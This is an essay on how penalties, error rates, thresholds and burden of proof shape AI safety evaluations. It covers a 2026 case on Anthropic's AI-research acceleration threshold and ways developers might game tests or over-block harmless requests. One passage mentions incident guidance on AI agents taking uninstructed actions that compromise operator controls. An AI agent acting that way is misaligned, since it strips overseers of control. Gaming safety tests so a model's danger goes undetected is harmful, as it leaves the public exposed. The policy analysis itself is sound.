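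The gap between the two standards can be large. Suppose evaluators reduce β to 3%, keep α at 0.1 and impose no fine. A developer that is certain its model is dangerous expects to lose €20 million and stays out. But a developer that thinks its model is 97% likely to be dangerous expects to gain about €6 million, because the model still has a 3% chance of being safe and worth €1 billion. If every applicant were like this second developer, about 52% of cleared models would be dangerous. Real applicants are presumably more confident in their models, so this is close to a worst case.

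Most companies also dislike risk, and Shi and colleagues find that this helps the regulator. They assume that an effective drug is worth $25 billion, a trial costs $200 million and a company has $5 billion in assets. With a single trial and a 0.5% chance of approving a useless drug, at most 38.8% of approved drugs are useless if companies care only about average profit. If companies are highly averse to risk, the limit falls to 22.9%. When approval requires two successful trials, the same aversion lowers the limit from 7.2% to 3.5%.

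Shi and colleagues assume in these calculations that a useless drug earns no more than $800 million on average, however much an effective one earns. The lower reward discourages companies that doubt their product. If dangerous AI models earn as much as safe ones, that deterrent is missing, and the limits would be higher.

Shi and colleagues also warn that a regulator may choose a test so strict that no company submits a model if it underestimates how much companies dislike risk. Small companies would probably drop out first. With the €357 million fine, a company with €20 billion in assets would submit a model it knew to be safe if the model was worth at least about €96 million. For a company with €500 million in assets, the model would have to be worth about €153 million, assuming each halving of its assets hurts it equally. The rule therefore gives large developers an advantage even when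 their models are no safer.

One response is to let companies choose the terms on which they are tested. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of options, each with its own threshold, reward and cost of entry. A company picks an option according to how likely it thinks its product is to be bad, so its choice can reveal a belief it would not report honestly if asked. The method requires the regulator to set the reward, which is difficult when the reward is whatever customers will pay for a new model.

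### Tests that a company can stop

Testing may continue for months, and a company that can choose when to stop can keep going until the results look good. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a single test (β = 5%), it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to remove this advantage. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, called an e-process, which is built so that a bad product's average score is at most 1 whenever the company stops. A bad product can still score well by luck, but the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company looks at the results.

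The regulator can then attach rewards to milestones, as long as the rewards, each divided by the score needed to earn it, add up to no more than the cost of entry. If entry costs €50 million, the regulator could allow €1 billion in profit at a score of 20, or €250 million at a score of 10 and another €500 million at 20 (€25 million + €25 million = €50 million). Whatever its strategy, a company with a bad product can't expect to earn more than it paid to enter. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays once at the start, whereas an earlier version by Bates and colleagues allowed for costs in every round but needed a fixed number of rounds.

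Milestones suit AI because developers already release models in stages, for example to trusted partners before the public. But the guarantee only limits the company's profit. A dangerous model still has up to a 10% chance of reaching the first milestone, at which point some customers will have it and could use it to cause harm.

The score is also hard to construct because the regulator has to know how a dangerous model would perform on the test, at least well enough to keep that model's score from rising on average. If evaluators allow the model too few tokens, it may fail one task after another, and each failure would count as evidence of safety. The method protects against luck and selective stopping, but not against systematic error in the test.

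### Several dangers at once

Singh and colleagues apply this framework to AI regulation in general. They look for rules under which every company expects to gain from entering the market if it meets a requirement and to lose if it breaks it. They prove that such rules exist only if mixing two models that break the requirement can never produce results that meet it, and the set of results that break it includes its boundary. The same approach can use penalties instead of permissions to sell.

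This condition often fails when a regulator tests for several dangers. Suppose the rule allows a model to give harmful help on fewer than 20% of biology requests and fewer than 20% of hacking requests. Model A helps with 30% of the biology requests and none of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. If the developer sends each request to A or B at random, the combined service helps with 15% of each type and meets both limits, although neither model has become safer. A malicious user with a biology question could keep asking until model A answered.

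The regulator could reject every service with such results, but it would then also reject an honest single model that scored 15% on both tests. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments on fairness and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data, so nobody has shown how serious the problem is for dangerous capabilities. Even so, setting a good threshold for each danger separately may not be enough.

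### Whether it is fair to punish by luck

A penalty can give every developer the right incentives in advance and still treat similar developers very differently afterwards. Suppose two equally careless developers release equally dangerous models. One is penalised €100 million, while the other gets a lucky evaluation result and keeps its profits.

The philosopher David Lewis discusses the same problem in criminal law in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, intending to kill. Dee hits and receives the maximum penalty for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. They are equally wicked and put their targets at equal risk. Punishing Dee more doesn't deter murder better either, because people who shoot to kill don't choose whether they hit.

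Lewis's best defence of the practice is that it works as a hidden lottery. Dee and Dum faced the same risk of the severe punishment, so in one sense they were treated the same. A historical example is decimation, in which an army punished a mutinous regiment by executing one soldier in ten. Lewis argues both sides of whether this is equal treatment. Everyone faces the same odds, and chance makes the difference, but the people who run the lottery choose to let chance decide. He finds no decisive objection, yet concludes that the defence is probably not good enough.

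The argument is somewhat stronger for fines on companies than for executions, since a company can recover from a fine. But Lewis assumes that everyone in the lottery is guilty. His argument therefore applies to the dangerous developer that escapes a fine, but fining the 9.5 safe developers in the 100-model example needs another justification.

Consent might provide one. *Punishment lottery*, Pomona College's notes on Lewis's article, compares his case with an ordinary lottery, whose losers have no complaint because they bought a ticket for the chance of winning. A developer is in a similar position if it submits a safe model for a chance at €1 billion, knowing that it runs a 10% risk of a €100 million penalty. The comparison is weaker if the developer must take the test to stay in business, or can't find out the odds because the benchmarks are classified. A public accusation of recklessness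 also wrongs a safe developer in a way that a charge for taking part in a risky industry does not.

Penalising developers only after their models cause harm would still involve luck. In the earlier example of a 10% chance of €1 billion of harm, one dangerous developer in ten would pay €1 billion and the other nine nothing. With the fairly good test, seven in ten dangerous developers would pay about €167 million each. The test treats dangerous developers much more equally, but it takes €167 million from one safe developer in ten. Someone who thinks punishing the innocent is much worse than sparing the guilty has a reason to prefer waiting for harm, provided society could survive it and the developer could pay for it.

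False alarms also threaten small developers more than large ones, even when every safe model has the same chance of triggering one. A large developer that releases 60 safe models over ten years can expect about six false alarms and can budget for the penalties. A start-up with only one safe model either pays nothing or loses €100 million, which may be enough to bankrupt it.

People harmed by a dangerous model that was cleared by luck never agreed to the risk. They had no say in the test and no share in the developer's profits. Reducing α by accepting a higher β would be fairer to safe developers, but it would shift more of the risk onto the public.

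## Where to set the threshold and who must prove what

A regulator can reduce false alarms without improving its test by raising the threshold. The price is more misses.

Suppose safe models score 40 on average and dangerous ones 60. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of models score within 10 points of their group's average. If evaluators flag every model that scores at least 50, they flag 16% of the safe models and miss 16% of the dangerous ones. If they lower the threshold to 45, they miss only 7% of the dangerous models but flag 31% of the safe ones.

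The last two columns of the table assume, as before, that making a model safe costs €60 million.

| Threshold | α | β | 1 − α − β | Lowest penalty that makes safety pay | Safe developer's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2% | 0.48 | €126 million | €63 million |
| 45 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 | €96 million | €30 million |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 0.68 | €88 million | €14 million |
| 55 | 7% | 31% | 0.62 | €96 million | €6 million |
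| 60 | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | €126 million | €3 million |

### Fewest costly mistakes or most deterrence

A regulator might want to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. If p is the share of models that are dangerous, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per model is

pβM + (1 − p)αA.

Raising the threshold slightly turns some correct flags into misses and some false alarms into correct clearances. The regulator should keep raising it until the two effects cancel out. This happens at the score where

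(likelihood of the score for a dangerous model) ÷ (likelihood for a safe model) = (1 − p)A ÷ pM.

In the example, the ratio on the left is e^((t − 50)/5) at a score of t, so the best threshold is 50 + 5 ln[(1 − p)A ÷ pM].

| Share of models that are dangerous | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | α | β | 1 − α − β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | The same | 58 | 4% | 42% | 0.54 |
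| 1 in 20 | The same | 65 | 1% | 68% | 0.31 |
| 1 in 20 | 19 times as high | 50 | 16% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 1 in 20 | 100 times as high | 42 | 43% | 3% | 0.53 |
| 1 in 20 | 1,000 times as high | 30 | 84% | 0.1% | 0.16 |

A regulator might instead want to give developers the strongest incentive to make their models safe, which means making 1 − α − β as large as possible. The best threshold is then the score that a safe model and a dangerous model are equally likely to get, which is 50 here. This threshold does not depend on the base rate or on how harmful each mistake is.

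A regulator that sets the threshold to minimise mistakes can weaken the incentive that made models safer. Suppose a flag costs a developer €150 million, one model in six is dangerous, and the regulator considers false alarms and misses equally bad. It sets the threshold at 58, and developers are willing to spend up to €81 million on safety. Many invest in safety, and the share of dangerous models falls to one in twenty. The regulator then minimises mistakes by raising the threshold to 65. Developers are now willing to spend at most €47 million, so those whose safety work costs €60 million stop doing it.

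### Standards of proof in court

*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004) found the same conflict in accident law. In its model, people choose whether to take care, and a court later judges their conduct from imperfect evidence. Deterrence is strongest if the court holds people liable whenever the evidence fits carelessness better than care, regardless of how common carelessness is.

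This resembles civil trials in common-law countries such as England and the United States. Their courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, but they exclude some evidence that would make verdicts more accurate on average. Even if studies showed that female doctors were more careful than male ones, a court would presumably not consider this in a negligence case, and it would usually exclude a doctor's earlier mistakes too. Demougin and Fluet conclude that these rules make sense as a way to encourage care, but not to minimise error.

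Demougin and Fluet also consider a society that dislikes mistaken verdicts even when they don't affect deterrence. In the example above, thresholds of 45 and 55 deter equally well. If 5 of 100 models are dangerous, evaluators make about 30 mistakes at 45 and 8 at 55, so the higher threshold seems better. If most models were dangerous, the lower threshold would seem better. They therefore place the burden of proof on whichever side makes the less likely claim.

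That conclusion assumes the two mistakes are equally bad. That is reasonable for a court, because the accident has already happened and a wrong verdict can't cause it again. But an evaluator who clears a dangerous model may allow the harm to happen. If such a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the mistakes at a threshold of 55 are about two and a half times as bad in total as those at 45.

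Their model supports a lower threshold for investigations after an incident, because the incident is itself evidence that the AI system is dangerous. If dangerous AI systems are 20 times as likely as safe ones to be involved in an incident, the threshold that deters best falls from 50 to about 35.

### Safe models that developers never release

In the accident model, the only choice is whether to take care. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, argues that such models give little guidance on where to set a threshold because they leave out chilling. A regulator that accounts for chilling must weigh the harm prevented by deterring dangerous acts against the benefits lost when people abandon safe ones.

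Kaplow finds that a government can generally do better by raising the penalty and the threshold together. In the first table, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 and the penalty from €88 million to €126 million leaves the incentive to invest in safety unchanged but reduces a safe developer's expected penalty from €14 million to €3 million.

For AI, this advice has two weaknesses. A start-up may be unable to pay the larger penalty. Also, at a threshold of 60, evaluators miss half of the dangerous models instead of 16%. Missing that many does little harm if nearly all developers make their models safe to avoid the penalty, but it could be disastrous if a few release dangerous models anyway.

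A higher threshold can also produce more mistaken penalties. Suppose that at a threshold of 50, developers with safe models each face a 16% risk of being wrongly flagged, and 20 of them are willing to release. Evaluators flag about three. If a threshold of 55 lowers the risk to 7% and 60 such developers are willing to release, evaluators flag about four. A regulator that judged its threshold by the number of wrongly flagged models would think the change had made things worse, even though each developer's risk had fallen.

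*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) compares legal decisions with medical ones. A sensible doctor considers how likely the patient is to be ill, how much an operation would help a sick patient and how much it would hurt a healthy one, rather than operating whenever illness is more than 50% likely. High stakes alone do not determine where to set the threshold, because they can make it worse both to operate on a healthy patient and to leave a sick one untreated.

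Kaplow notes that the comparison suits rules about future conduct better than penalties meant to influence people beforehand. An evaluation before release can serve both purposes. It can stop a particular model, and the doctor's reasoning is appropriate for that decision. The prospect of a fine can also influence how developers build the next model, and there deterrence and chilling matter more. A regulator could therefore reasonably set a lower score for requiring safeguards than for imposing a fine.

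### When a better test misses more

A more accurate test lowers both error rates if the threshold stays at 50. But a regulator with a better test may want to move the threshold, which can raise one of the error rates. Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020), in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error*, show that this can happen in criminal courts. Kaplow and Shavell had assumed that greater accuracy lowers both error rates.

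Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With a crude test, on which scores have a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, the best threshold is 31. At that threshold, evaluators miss 2.8% of the dangerous models and flag 72% of the safe ones. With the original test, the best threshold rises to 42. The share of safe models flagged falls to 43%, but the share of dangerous models missed rises to 3.4%. The expected harm from mistakes is much lower, so the original test is better on average, though people who care only about catastrophe might still object to the additional misses.

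Mungan and colleagues also ask which standard voters would choose. In their model, typical voters want courts to convict more often than is best for society, but their fear of being convicted by mistake stops them from wanting as many convictions as would maximise deterrence. Few voters develop advanced AI models, so this fear would restrain them less. They might favour a threshold so low that they lose useful products without noticing.

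### Sampling error and safety margins

Each score is an estimate of what a model can do. A model that can solve half of all tasks of a certain kind will usually score a little above or below 50% on a sample of 100. The standard error, the typical size of the difference, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score below 50% about 13% of the time. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points and this would happen about 2% of the time. Extra tasks reduce the error less if they closely resemble each other, since a model that fails one will probably fail the rest.

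Adding more tasks can't remove most of the errors in the two-group example. α and β are both 16% when each score comes from 100 tasks, and unlimited tasks would reduce them only to about 12%. The remaining errors occur because some safe models really perform better on the test than some dangerous ones.

Developers can allow for sampling error by setting the threshold below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a true success rate of 50% dangerous and accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing a model at that level. With 100 tasks, it needs a margin of about 8 points, so it sets the threshold at 42% and flags 43% of the safe models. With 400 tasks, it needs a margin of only 4 points and flags about 26% of the safe models. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt for its cyber tests. At that price, running the extra 300 tasks once would cost about $3,000, though writing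 good new tasks costs far more.

An early-warning threshold includes a further margin to give the developer time to prepare. If scores rise by 3 points a month and safeguards take four months to build, the threshold must be at least 12 points below the dangerous level. This produces many more false alarms, but each one does less harm if the developer only has to prepare safeguards and run more tests. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm, the formula for minimising the harm from mistakes lowers the threshold by 11.5 points.

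### How weak tests delay the warning

A warning can still come too late if the tests detect danger poorly. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), models become more dangerous by one level per period on a scale from 0 to 10. Evaluators want to know when models pass level 5. They have tests for different levels, and their estimate is the highest level that any test has detected.

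The sensitivity of the tests, r, determines how quickly evaluators notice that models have crossed the threshold. If r is constant, the chance that they have not noticed by the time models are d levels past the threshold is e^(−rd). At one level past, this chance is 14% if r is 2 and 61% if r is 0.5.

| Setup | Chance of never noticing, sensitive tests | Chance of never noticing, weaker tests | Average delay if noticed (sensitive; weaker) |
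|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good tests at every level | Almost none | Just under 10% | 0.5; 1.5 periods |
| Few tests above level 6 | About 10% | 40% | Just under 0.5; 1.27 periods |
| Few tests above level 6, threshold also above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% | About 1 period for both |

The average delay can be misleading because it leaves out the crossings that nobody notices. With the weaker tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods when evaluators have few tests above level 6, even though detection gets much worse.

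A regulator that sets a high threshold to avoid false alarms needs good tests for dangers above it, and those tests are the hardest to build. Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their effort between tests for abilities close to what models already have and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that developers facing a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then look for evidence to justify dismissing them.

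Their model assumes that false alarms never happen, so lowering the threshold has no downside. The model can therefore show how a higher threshold delays detection, but not how low the threshold should be. They suggest extending it to include false alarms.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone knows where the threshold is. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) found that people who do not know exactly where a court will draw the line may take too much care or too little, as drivers can when a speed camera is unreliable.

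Suppose a developer has a model that scores 70. Each point it removes from the score costs €2 million in safety work and lost usefulness, and a flag costs €100 million. If the developer knows the threshold is 50, it spends €40 million to reach it. If it is unsure of the threshold, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points, its cheapest choice is to reduce the score to about 42, spending €57 million to do so. If the standard deviation is 25 points, its cheapest choice is to leave the score at 70. Its expected penalty is then €79 million, whereas reducing the score to 50 would bring its expected total cost to €90 million because it would still risk a flag.

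A little vagueness therefore makes this developer too cautious, while a lot makes it careless. The classified US benchmarks for cyber capabilities could have either effect, depending on how well companies can guess what officials will tolerate. Terms like "hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition of a Critical model create similar uncertainty even when the whole document is public.

### Showing danger or showing safety

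Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a disagreement about who should prove what. Righetti, who wants harder and more convincing tests, assumes policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should be required to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries commonly do.

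Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. If the regulator may act only when a model's score is at least three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, the threshold is 55.5, and evaluators flag 6% of safe models and miss 33% of dangerous ones. If a developer must instead show that its score is at least three times as likely for a safe model, the threshold is 44.5, and evaluators flag 33% of safe models and miss 6% of dangerous ones. Both rules deter equally well. If the evidence only has to favour one side slightly, the threshold is 50 under both rules, so it doesn't matter who has the burden.

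Since deterrence is the same, the choice depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each mistake does. If one model in twenty is dangerous, placing the burden of proof on developers is better when a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs €100 million, a miss would have to do more than €1.9 billion of harm on average. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, that disaster would have to cost more than €19 billion. A serious pandemic would cost far more, while many cyberattacks would cost less, so the burden could reasonably differ between biology and hacking.

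The case for placing the burden on developers is weaker if they have no way to meet it. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers prove they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but concede nobody can do this yet. Developers might have to offer broader risk assessments instead. AISI has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A strict rule could therefore block every advanced model, which is also a drawback of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal.

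One compromise is a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards, describes how they could lead to harm and shows that its precautions keep the risk below a limit set by the regulator. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a sketch of a safety case for the risk of cyberattacks. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, such as how well the company protects the model from theft, and a reviewer can challenge each step.

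Lawyers also distinguish the burden of persuading the decision-maker from the burden of producing evidence, which determines who loses if nobody presents any. The case for placing the second burden on developers is stronger than the case for the first, because developers control the models and most of the data. If regulators had to produce the evidence, a developer could protect itself by testing as little as possible. California's SB 53 already separates the two burdens to some extent, since developers must publish their assessments but the Attorney General has to prove a violation.

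### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic faced several of these problems at once in November 2026, when it had to decide whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions that must hold. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other resources.

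In May, METR objected that a staff survey in Anthropic's February report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the question wording could have affected the answers. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

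A figure of 1.97 can't establish whether Anthropic was above or below 2. If the standard error were 0.4, there would be a 47% chance that the true figure was at least 2. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof, because in August Anthropic would have struggled to show that it was below the threshold, and METR would have struggled to show that Anthropic was above it.

METR published its own assessment on 5 November, after a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

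Outsiders can't easily check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with data on unreleased models, which a regulator relying on public tests would lack.

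The wording of the threshold matters as much as the measurement. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic was therefore still below the threshold if AI's own contribution has to reach 2, but had probably reached it if the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the policy the second way and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

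Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research.

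Acting on an expectation makes sense for an early warning, because waiting for proof would use up the time the warning is supposed to provide. OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned similarly when they adopted precautionary protections in 2025. But a company has wide freedom in deciding what it expects. A regulator that wanted to punish Anthropic for declaring too late that the threshold had been met would have to prove what the company had expected in August, probably from internal documents.

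The pace of research also affects how early every other warning has to come. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In the earlier example, scores rose by 3 points a month and safeguards took four months to build, so the threshold had to be 38, which is 12 points below the dangerous level of 50. That threshold would flag 58% of the safe models. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the threshold has to fall to 26, which would flag 92% of them. It can stay at 38 if developers can build their safeguards in two months instead of four.

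## How developers adapt to an unreliable test

The calculations so far took α and β as given, but a developer can influence both. It decides how hard to look for dangers, and often who does the testing and what the tester gets to see. Some of this influence is legitimate, such as repairing a broken task that caused a false alarm, but it can also get a dangerous model cleared.

### When gaming the test costs less than safety

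With the fairly good test (α = 0.1, β = 0.3) and a safety cost of €60 million, a penalty of €100 million was just enough to make safety worth paying for. That changes if the developer can spend €20 million on tricks that raise the chance of the test missing its unsafe model from 30% to 70%. Gaming the test then costs €50 million, including an expected penalty of €30 million. A safe model costs €70 million, including an expected penalty of €10 million from false positives, so the developer games the test.

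A larger penalty still works in this case because evaluators flag the gamed model 30% of the time and a safe one only 10%. Making the model safe costs less than gaming the test once the penalty passes €200 million. But if the tricks raised the chance of a miss to 92%, evaluators would flag the gamed model only 8% of the time, less often than a safe one, and raising the penalty would make gaming more attractive.

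*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives the general condition that a larger fine removes hidden misconduct only if the monitor flags hidden misconduct more often than honest conduct. The paper models the training of AI systems, not the regulation of firms, but the condition only compares payoffs, so it should hold for any firm that picks the cheapest option. A regulator can't check this condition from its average error rates, because it depends on the error rate for developers who are trying to hide something.

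### Not looking, or not looking hard

A developer that suspects its model is dangerous may prefer not to test it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could help with a weapon. A thorough test costs €2 million, and if it finds the danger, the developer has to add safeguards for €60 million, so testing costs €20 million on average. If the developer doesn't test, suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a real danger and would then impose a €100 million penalty. Not testing then costs €6 million on average. Outsiders would have to discover more than two-thirds of such dangers for testing to be cheaper.

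This prediction is based on incentives, and Anthropic's behaviour in August is some evidence against it. After disclosing its first incidents, the company searched its transcripts for more, although anything it found could have added to its legal exposure. It may have had other reasons to search, since regulators and customers were already paying attention.

Rules on conduct limit this response. California fines large developers that do not publish their risk assessments, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. A developer under these rules can't skip testing, but it can test with little effort. A developer that chose a small token budget could miss serious abilities without falsifying anything, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it chose the budget in order to miss them. AISI's experiments with token budgets document the effect of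 low effort but not the motive for it.

In the opinion essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers also shape findings through the access they give outside evaluators and the results they feature in their safety reports. According to the essay, they have mostly used this influence to promote alarming results, because a model that looks dangerous also looks powerful. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass an evaluation before release. Penalties give developers a reason to play down danger, but a high score is still useful advertising. A developer that deliberately tests its model's hacking skills badly gives up a way to impress customers who want software repaired.

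### Improving the score without reducing the danger

A developer can train a model to fail the tasks in a published test while leaving the underlying skill intact. Companies have optimised for ordinary benchmarks, where they want high scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. A developer could similarly test many variants to find one with a low danger score, but the Meta case doesn't show that any company has done so.

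An obvious defence is to keep the test questions secret. Dave and colleagues explored this by simulating 40 monthly rounds of a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the companies' decisions, and in others the companies followed fixed rules. Each benchmark rewarded a different mix of six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. The companies could not see the exact mix, but could infer it from their scores and invest accordingly. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched.

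In the runs with language models, this gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on three when the evaluator replaced public benchmarks with hidden ones. It widened on those three in all ten runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

The hidden questions tested a somewhat different mix of abilities from the public ones. The clinical benchmark, for example, mainly tested knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit for reasoning, where the companies had invested more. Scores rose, but medical users were no better off. When the hidden and public versions tested the same mix, the consistent widening disappeared. Secrecy therefore helps only if the secret questions measure the same danger as the public ones. A secret virology test that gave too much credit for general reasoning could flag models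 that reason well but have little laboratory know-how.

Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They chose the mix of abilities in each benchmark and computed customers' satisfaction instead of observing it. Which gaps widened also depended on the other benchmarks in the market. When the market began with a benchmark for specialist expertise, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. Real companies might work out and exploit the hidden questions, but nobody told the simulated companies to do so. The simulation also leaves out companies' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, and the researchers don't know how the mechanism would work under a regulator that decides who may enter the market.

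### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Developers who can choose their evaluator have a reason to pick a lenient one, whether or not their models are safe. In the earlier threshold example, an evaluator that flagged models at a score of 50 had an α and β of 16% each, while one that flagged them only at 60 had an α of 2% and a β of 50%. If a flag costs €100 million, switching to the second evaluator saves the developer of a dangerous model €34 million on average and the developer of a safe one €14 million. Because both gain, a regulator can't infer from a switch that a developer's model is dangerous. After switching, developers will spend at most €48 million on safety instead of €68 million, so those whose safety work costs €60 million stop doing it.

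The best-known precedents come from outside AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and companies still pay the large accounting firms that audit them. Dave and colleagues added a related conflict of interest to their simulation, in which the evaluator charged companies for each submission, let them publish their best result and gave paying customers early information about new benchmarks.

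They ran this version only twice with language models. In both runs, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened a little, and average spending on safety fell slightly. The market also became less concentrated, whereas 30 runs with fixed rules gave weak evidence of more concentration. Two runs can at most suggest a direction. The simulated companies bought extra attempts and information from a single evaluator, so the experiment didn't test what happens when companies can choose an evaluator with lower standards.

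Developers can't choose their tester when a government does the testing, as the National Security Agency does for cyber capabilities in the United States. Illinois lets developers choose their auditor but forbids fees that depend on the findings. That removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

### Keeping a model in-house

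If the penalty depends on release, a developer can avoid it by using the model only internally. With the fairly good test and a €100 million penalty, a safe model had to earn at least €70 million to be worth releasing. A developer whose model would earn less can still use it to write code or help train the next model, and then has no reason to spend €60 million to make it safe. The penalty keeps the model away from customers but doesn't make it less dangerous if it gets out or someone steals it.

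Developers use models internally that they have not released, and METR needed data on such models to see how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. A company may hold a model back because its safety tests are unfinished or because the model costs too much to run for the public, so internal use alone doesn't show that developers fear penalties. For the most valuable models, a company that delayed release would probably lose more in sales than it avoided in penalties.

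Regulators can also extend the rules to internal use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that three US agencies published in October on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. An event counts as an incident if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance gives developers a way to report such incidents, but it is voluntary and imposes no penalty for not reporting them.

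### Blocking harmless requests

A developer can also reduce its risk of a penalty by making its safeguards stricter than safety requires. Suppose a model's safeguards are adequate, but a safeguard evaluation has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging them, which would cost the developer €100 million. A stricter filter would reduce that chance to 4%, saving the developer €6 million on average. It would also block another 1.5% of 500 million harmless biology questions, or 7.5 million of them. If each answer would have earned the developer 10 cents in profit and been worth €1 to the user, the developer loses €750,000 and users lose €7.5 million.

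The developer installs the filter because users bear most of the cost. Competition weakens this incentive, since a researcher who keeps getting refusals may cancel a subscription worth far more than 10 cents. However, if all developers face the same test and penalty, rivals may be just as cautious.

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted precautionary safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models needed them, so companies will accept some unnecessary blocking. Legal penalties can't explain those decisions, because the main fines did not yet apply. The claim that the new laws will make developers block more is still a prediction, and testing it would require figures on blocked harmless requests from before and after the laws took effect.

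### When regulators adapt too

An agency with limited staff decides how many models to test according to what it expects to find. Game theorists call this the inspection game. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analysed crime as a game between criminals and the police and concluded that a larger penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged.

Suppose again that skipping safety saves a developer €60 million, and that a test is 60 percentage points more likely to flag a dangerous model than a safe one. If the penalty for a flagged model is €200 million and the agency tests half of all models, skipping safety adds €60 million in expected penalties (0.5 × 0.6 × €200 million), which cancels out the saving. Every developer would therefore pay for safety if the agency tested more than half of all models, and none would if it tested fewer.

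The agency's decision to test depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose a test costs the agency €1 million, catching a dangerous model is worth €10 million, and each false alarm costs €5 million in complaints and lost credibility. If 20% of models are dangerous, a test yields an average of €1.4 million from catches and loses €0.4 million to false alarms, leaving €1 million, which exactly covers its cost. If fewer models were dangerous, the agency would stop testing, and developers would then stop paying for safety. The only stable outcome, where neither side has a reason to change its behavior, is that the agency tests half of all models and 20% of all models are dangerous.

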